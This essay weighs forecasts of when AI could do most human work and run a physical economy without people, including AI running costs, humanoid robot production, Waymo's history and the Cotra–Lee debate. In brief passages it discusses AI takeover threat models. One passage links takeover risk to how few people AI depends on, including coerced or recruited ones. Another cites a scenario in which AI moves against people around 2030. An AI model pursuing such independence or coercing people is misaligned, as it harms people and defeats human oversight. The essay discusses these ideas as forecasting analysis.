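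The two sides are closer than they sound, since the critic agreed that merely human-level AI would need cheap, human-like bodies. The building-site tests of the G1 support this point, though the controls were partly to blame for the results. The more important disagreement is about order, as the critics expect AI to automate research first and then use that research to produce the robots. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra similarly leans towards brains rather than bodies as the bigger bottleneck.

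The forecast needs a separate step for chips and power only because it requires AI to be in use at scale. AI that costs $25 an hour could still use more than 30 GPUs per worker at 2023 prices, so replacing a billion workers would take tens of billions of GPUs. If the forecast is read as requiring only that the technology exists at that price, the chips and power step is unnecessary, as is part of the robot step.

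### Twenty-five dollars an hour

The running-cost step lowers the estimate more than any other, and it is based on a comparison with the human brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. They put 2023 hardware at about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain, and expect at most a hundredfold improvement within 15 years because they see no real successor to transistors. AI would then have to use a thousand times less computing than a brain.

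They think there is an 80% chance that AI needs between 10,000 times less and 10,000 times more than a brain. If that uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, its standard deviation is about 3.1 orders of magnitude, and the chance of needing at least 1,000 times less is 17%. This rough reconstruction comes close to their 16%.

The result depends heavily on where the curve is centred. Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, 10^15 FLOP/s, is five to six orders of magnitude lower than the forecast's. Moving the centre down by 5.5 orders of magnitude alone raises the probability of this step from 17% to 79%, and the whole forecast from 0.4% to about 2%. A tenfold better chip raises the step's probability only to 26%.

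The critic thought experience had already refuted the brain estimate. It implied that matching human vision would take millions of times more computing than anyone had ever used, yet AI had already matched people on many visual tasks. It also implied that GPT-3 would be about as capable as a brain with 1,000 neurons. The authors replied that they believed neither of these things. They said AI was already far better than brains at some tasks and did not have to simulate neurons precisely, though they expected the first AGI to be expensive and uneven in its abilities.

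Their wide range does allow for AI much more efficient than a brain. But if they accept that AI already outperforms the brain by so much in vision and language, it is odd to keep the curve centred on the brain. They could answer that brains are most efficient at the remaining tasks, which might be true of physical skills.

AI's running costs also look much lower than a 16% chance would suggest. At its 2023 price, an H100 costs about 75 cents an hour over five years, including electricity. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights fits on 13 of them, so running it costs about $10 an hour for one user, and less per user when it serves many at once. This estimate leaves out buildings, staff and profit, but it also assumes a chip from 2022. A limit of $25 an hour is not demanding for models of roughly GPT-4's estimated size.

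Such a model can't do nearly all human work, so the step isn't settled. An AI that could might be much larger, think for much longer, or need many copies to do one person's job. If it needed as many weights as the brain has synapses, the 1,250 H100s required to hold them would cost more than $900 an hour unless they were shared.

Physical work must also cost no more than the same $25, and its cost depends on how the robot and running-cost steps interact. A robot that works at a third of a person's speed might cost $15 for each hour's worth of human work. The AI must then run for three hours, which adds $30 if the robot has 13 GPUs to itself, for a total of $45. If ten robots share the GPUs, the AI adds only $3 and the total is $18. A faster robot therefore also reduces the AI cost per job, and a slow robot is more likely to stay within the $25 limit if the AI is cheaper to run.

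The 60% estimate for robots seems reasonable, or perhaps a little low, given how much robots have improved since 2023. Producing enough robots may be harder than making them capable. If makers ship about 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and output doubles every year, it passes a billion a year around 2041. If output doubles every two years, it reaches about 18 million a year in 2043, far too few to do most of the world's manual work however well each robot performs.

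## When AI could run its own physical economy: the Cotra–Lee debate

Even a robot cheap enough to hire depends on people to mine the copper for its motors, run the factories that make its chips and replace its worn-out joints. AI reaches the self-sufficiency milestone when it no longer needs any of these people. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Bio Anchors and now works at METR, prefers this milestone because she thinks arguments about whether AGI already exists are unproductive. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) thought it plausible that within 5 to 10 years an AI population could survive and keep growing without humans.

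In a debate that Asterisk published in 2026, Cotra said that AI would more likely than not be able to run its own physical economy within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, put the chance at less than 10% within twenty years. His median estimate was fifty years, and he gave a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee also thinks it will take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with all the useful characteristics of a human body to between 100 million and a billion cost-effective robots. Going from one robot to a billion takes about 30 doublings, so his estimate implies a doubling every four to eight months, about as fast as humanoid production has been growing. Most of his fifty years must therefore come before that prototype exists, so he and Cotra disagree mainly about when a good enough robot will exist.

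### Bodies that last

Lee thinks humanoid robots' hands are far behind human hands, but he considers durability at least as important. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. If a robot has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out, hardly anyone will buy it.

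Lee's example is Starship, whose delivery robots are wheeled boxes that carry meals at four miles an hour. He visited the company six years before the debate and wrote that its robots seemed about to spread everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though the hardware needed no breakthrough. He suspects that maintenance and thin profit margins held them back.

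Cotra leans towards thinking that software is the reason humanoids are not very useful today. If she is right, better AI would make the existing bodies useful. Factories are already making more of them. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) supports her view with older examples. People have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

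These examples are good evidence that simple hands can do a lot under intelligent control. They don't answer Lee's point about repair, because people maintained those manipulators and prostheses. Cotra's best reply would be that robots can repair robots, but the repair robots would have to be reliable and dexterous enough.

### The last one percent

Even good robots might leave a few jobs undone in many places. Lee's examples are mining, logging, climbing telephone poles and moving through crawl spaces to connect cables. For most tasks, he says, a simple machine can do 90% of the work more cheaply than a humanoid, as long as a person brings it the parts. Companies will therefore keep combining specialised robots with people. If a robot at a mine in Chile can do every job except one, a person still has to be there to do it.

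Cotra imagines millions of robots with only thousands of people helping them. Lee thinks it would take far more people, perhaps tens of millions, because the remaining jobs are so scattered. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, added that companies may have little incentive to automate obscure suppliers.

Cotra replies that developers won't have to automate each job separately. Early programs each did one thing, such as arithmetic or chess, but language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time from very broad training. She expects general-purpose robots to learn physical jobs in the same way. The robot models of 2026 partly support this, since they can attempt tasks they weren't trained on, but they fail too often to replace the person in Chile.

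Binder instead argues that if people must still do one task in twenty, everyone who used to do the other nineteen can switch to it, so production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of workers. If people must still do 1% of tasks, production can grow 100-fold. If production doubles every year, 20-fold growth takes a little over four years, and Binder expects AI to have automated most of the remaining tasks by then.

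This assumes that people can move to where the work is and learn to do it. Even if they can, the argument is about growth, not self-sufficiency. An economy 20 times as large in which people do 5% of the tasks would still stop if the people disappeared. Industry could therefore grow explosively well before AI reached Cotra's milestone.

### Knowledge nobody wrote down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular problem, and much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it without having written it down.

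Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work while the experts are still there, because they would profit from automating it. She adds that a sufficiently general AI could do an unfamiliar job badly at first, then improve by reading and experimenting.

Lee questions whether profit would motivate companies to replace a chip factory's workers. Doing so would save their salaries, but he doubts the factory would run much faster without them, and he assumes that most routine work there is already automated. Cotra answers that the main gain would come from building more factories, since AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make. Collier points out that a lack of trained workers is a common explanation for why America struggles to make more of its own chips.

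Cotra has the stronger argument about incentives. Her scenario also gives AI years to learn alongside the experts, whereas in Lee's the experts vanish overnight. But her second reply may be too optimistic about speed, because an AI that experiments on a production line has to wait for the machines, however fast it thinks. Lee says he doesn't know enough about the semiconductor industry to have a strong view, and neither offers data on how much of the experts' knowledge is tacit.

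### Self-driving cars as a precedent

Lee is pessimistic largely because he watched self-driving cars take longer than people expected. The history of these cars goes back to races that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held for driverless vehicles.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2004 | No car gets further than eight miles in DARPA's first desert race |
| 2005 | Five cars finish a desert course of about 130 miles |
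| 2007 | Six cars finish a course through a mock town with other traffic |
| 2009 | Google starts its self-driving project, later called Waymo |
| October 2015 | A blind man rides alone through Austin in a Google car with a top speed of 25 mph |
| October 2020 | Waymo opens a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix |
| May 2024 | Waymo gives about 50,000 paid rides a week |
| Late 2026 | Waymo gives more than 500,000 a week with about 4,000 cars |

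The 2015 ride and the Phoenix opening come from Waymo (2020), the ride counts from Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026), and the number of cars from Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026). Waymo took 13 years to get from the mock town to a public service in one city, and another six to reach 4,000 cars. Lee says Waymo's software already handled 99% of cases correctly about ten years ago. But reaching 99.99% means eliminating 99 of every 100 remaining failures, and nobody could predict how long that would take.

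Some of those failures are still hard to eliminate. Waymo changed its software after its cars drove improperly near stopped school buses in Austin, but its co-chief executive said the change was not a complete fix because every situation with a bus is different (Claims Journal, *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026*, 2026).

The cars also still need people. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in California between July and September. That is about four times per 100 rides, or once every 200 miles, and the rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter. The cost is small for a taxi company, but the need for this help is a good example of Lee's last one percent.

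The precedent gives Lee less support on how fast the technology spreads once it works. Waymo's rides rose tenfold in at most 31 months, doubling about every nine months. If its fleet grew that fast, it would go from 4,000 cars to a million in six years. Waymo reportedly plans to grow even faster, to 20,000 cars by the end of 2027.

Growth has not been smooth, though. In early December, Waymo's rides were still closer to half a million a week than to the million it had aimed for in 2026. In California, where it gives most of its rides, September's weekly total was only 8% above April's. Waymo also kept its cars off freeways for more than two months in the summer, and FOX 13, a local station, reports that it withdrew them again in November (*Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities*).

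General robots resemble self-driving cars in that impressive demonstrations come years before reliable service, and rare situations cause much of the delay. But robots could take longer than cars did, for two reasons. First, Waymo started with a vehicle that already worked. Waymo's *Scaling our fleet through U.S. manufacturing* (2025) describes a factory in Arizona that fits its sensors and computers to finished Jaguar cars. Carmakers had spent a century making cars durable and easy to repair, which nobody has yet done for humanoids. Second, general robots have to learn many jobs, not just driving.

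In other respects, robots could progress faster than self-driving cars did. Waymo needed extreme reliability before it could carry its first passenger, because a car that makes a mistake can kill a stranger. A robot behind a factory fence can drop a part and try again, and its owner can rearrange the factory to suit it. Robot developers can also start from models that already recognise objects and follow instructions, which Google's engineers did not have in 2009.

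A forecast based on this precedent depends heavily on how advanced robots are today. If they are where self-driving cars were in 2007, a general robot service would open in 2039, too late for Cotra's ten years. If they are where self-driving cars were in 2015, it would open in 2031. Robots that complete 60% to 80% of unfamiliar short tasks seem closer to the cars of 2007, but they could develop faster than the cars did, because the developers of self-driving cars did not have AI that could do research.

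### People who take instructions from AI

AI that is ahead of robotics can speed it up by designing better motors, writing control software and analysing failures. Suppose robots are on the 2007 schedule, with nine years of work left in 2030. If three of those years are testing that can't be sped up, and AI does the other six years' work three times as fast, the remaining work takes five years and the robots arrive in 2035 instead of 2039.

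Before robots are ready, AI could also expand industry by telling people what to do. *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay from the research group Forethought, describes this as the first of three stages. A worker might wear a camera and an earpiece so that an AI could see the work and explain each step. The essay estimates that this could raise physical output to ten times today's level within a few years.

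Part of the gain would come from bringing ordinary workers closer to the best. If an average worker assembles 100 parts a day and the best assembles 150, raising everyone to the best worker's level increases output by half, but if the best assembles 500, output rises fivefold. A reader's comment on *The industrial explosion* relays David Manheim's objection that the essay assumes worker quality is normally distributed, and that the best workers may be much further above average than this allows.

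Tenfold still looks too high for a few years. Instructions can't supply missing machines or electricity, and some of what the best workers do depends on manual skill. In Binder's model of the transition, AI can do all the cognitive work people do, yet total production still takes several years to double. Electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and two more to double again. His model leaves out new technology, which explains some of the difference from tenfold, but new technology also needs factories.

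Lee accepts that AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything people do, though he hopes people would refuse. Cotra thinks the risk of an AI takeover depends heavily on how many people AI still needs. She guesses that AI today depends on tens of millions of people, so it would need the cooperation of much of society. If it depended on only a few thousand, it might manage with people it had coerced or recruited.

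### Robots that build robots

In the second stage, robots also take over the physical work, including building more robots. Forethought thinks that with AI that can do all cognitive work and today's physical technology, robots and factories could copy themselves about once a year. Its researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill think the case for a self-reinforcing loop is stronger in physical industry than in software (*When will AI transform the physical world?*).

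Binder reaches a similar doubling time from US government data. His method has three steps:

1. Take the tables for 2017, which show what each of 402 industries buys from the others and how much equipment it uses.
2. Replace the workers with robots and computer chips, which the economy also has to produce.
3. Calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system could expand if it reinvested its output, using a method that the mathematician John von Neumann devised.

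He calculates that this economy would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he includes construction time. Today's economy grows far more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of its output, and extra factories would be no use without extra workers. The labor limit disappears if factories also make the workers. Reinvesting only half the output would give a doubling time of 20 months, and making the robots and chips ten times as expensive would barely change the result. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

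AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in 2025, includes a cruder calculation in its notes. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that Tesla's Shanghai factory makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year. If the factory weighed as much per square foot of floor area as the Empire State Building, it would weigh about 600,000 tons, so it would produce its own weight in cars in about five months. But its steel, batteries and chips come from suppliers, who would have to expand too. Binder's tables include the suppliers, so his calculation is better evidence.

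Both calculations assume what Lee disputes, that robots can do all the work. The tables record what a chip factory buys, but they have no entry for what its technicians know. They also can't show how long a general-purpose robot will last, and durability affects the doubling time directly. If robots add new robots at a rate b, as a share of the existing stock each year, and last L years on average, then

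growth = b − 1/L

doubling time = 0.69 / growth

With b = 0.69, the stock would double every year if robots never wore out. Otherwise:

| Average working life | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 14 months |
| 5 years | 17 months |
| 3 years | 23 months |
| 2 years | 43 months |
| 17 months or less | The stock never doubles |

Lee's robot that breaks down every week would be far below the last row unless other robots could fix it cheaply. But moderately durable robots would be enough, since extending a robot's life from five years to ten cuts the doubling time by only three months.

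### Machines smaller than robots

Forethought's third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things with atomic precision. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times of a week at this stage. Cotra thinks something like this could come first, if people and robots in laboratories, directed by superintelligent AI, made small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. This route would avoid most of Lee's objections because it would not need humanoid robots.

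The argument for such speeds draws on biology. *AI 2027* notes that some plants and insects double their numbers in weeks, and bacteria in hours. One reader of Forethought's essay objected to using biological doubling times as an upper bound on how fast machines could multiply, since evolution was under no pressure to produce the fastest possible design.

That is a fair point about the ultimate limits, but it doesn't help date this stage. Insects show that something can copy itself in weeks, but they only make more insects, and nobody knows how to design one that makes computer chips. Lee compares the problem to building a bird. Engineers can build airplanes that outperform birds in some ways, but not a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. He accepts that a smart enough AI would probably find a way, but thinks it could take decades. Cotra doesn't think anyone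 can rule out a faster route, which is one reason her forecast is much earlier than his.

### A million robots a month

*AI 2027* fits the first two stages into a single year. In the scenario, AI far surpasses people at every mental task by the end of 2027. America and China then create special economic zones for new factories in 2028, and high pay attracts displaced workers to them. The AI uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct the workers in every detail of construction. Existing factories switch to robot production about five times as fast as factories switched to war production in the Second World War.

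In the AI 2027 scenario, the zones make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. On its own, this robot economy would double in about a year, but it grows faster at first because it can buy materials and machines from the human economy. One of the scenario's coauthors wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that AI could move against people as early as 2030, once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them.

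Other estimates of a robot build-up are slower:

| | Who runs the expansion | Robots a year | Time to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denain and Rivière | Ordinary engineers and workers | 1.5–3 million humanoids, perhaps 5–10 million | 3 years |
| Binder | AI that can do people's cognitive work | Tens of millions, of all kinds | A few years |
| AI 2027 | Superintelligent AI | 12 million, of all kinds | 1 year |

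Twelve million robots would be an extraordinary number only if they could do skilled work. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers already made 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, presumably mostly simple ones. They also expect robots building robots to speed up production only after companies have deployed many capable robots, which would be too late to help much in the first year.

One year therefore looks too short for the build-up, even with superintelligent planners. In Binder's model, machine tools are scarce at first, and new power generation takes years to build. The scenario's AI avoids some of these delays by converting existing factories, but workers still have to install the new equipment, and gear suppliers have to expand. Still, if the build-up took four years instead of one, the robots would arrive in 2031, much closer to Cotra's forecast than to Lee's.

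### From a million robots to a billion

Once there are a million robots that can do most manual work, the remaining time until AI could run its own physical economy depends on how many robots it needs and how quickly their number doubles. If it needs a billion, the number would have to double about ten times. That would take ten years if it doubled every twelve months, or five years if it doubled every six.

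| From one million to | Doublings | Every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3.3 | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 100 million | 6.6 | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 13 years |
| 1 billion | 10 | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |

A six-month doubling time is easier to sustain near the top of the table than near the bottom. A few million robots can get their steel and electricity from the existing economy, but a billion would need their own mines and power plants. At that scale, Binder's doubling time of one to two years looks more realistic.

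Self-sufficiency may not take a billion robots, though. If AI needs tens of millions of people today, a similar number of equally capable robots might replace them. A million robots at the end of 2030, doubling every year, would become 64 million by the end of 2036. Cotra's forecast could therefore come true without an unusually fast build-up, but it requires a million robots about as capable and durable as people within roughly four years, which seems unlikely without a lot of help from AI. Lee's forecast of less than 10% in twenty years, by contrast, depends on slow progress. He estimates that the build-up takes 10 to 20 years. If it took 10, he would have to be confident that nobody will have a good prototype by 2036, however much AI speeds up the research.

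### What would change their minds

Collier asked both of them what they would look for over the next two or three years.

| Observation | Whose test | Effect on that person's view |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose robotics makes no progress | Cotra | Later, at least for the route through robots |
| Robots take over few additional tasks in chip factories, power plants and the like | Cotra | Later |
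| Humanoids quickly become more numerous, cheaper and easier to repair | Lee | Earlier |
| Robotics advances quickly, but companies buy few humanoids | Lee | People will remain essential |

Cotra would also like graphs of how fast robot hands are improving and how many humanoids factories make, and an estimate of how good a hand engineers could build for $100 million. Above all, she wants someone to map everything AI depends on, from mines to power plants, and count the people it still needs. Lee thinks cheap, reliable humanoids with crude hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

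By late 2026, general-purpose robotics had clearly not stagnated, and humanoid shipments had grown quickly. But most humanoids were performing, guiding visitors or collecting data, and buyers still had little evidence about repairs, the issue Lee cares about most. Cotra and Lee would also interpret some evidence differently. If a chip factory halved its staff by using specialised machines and no humanoids, Cotra would count that as progress towards self-sufficient AI, while Lee would focus on the workers who remained.
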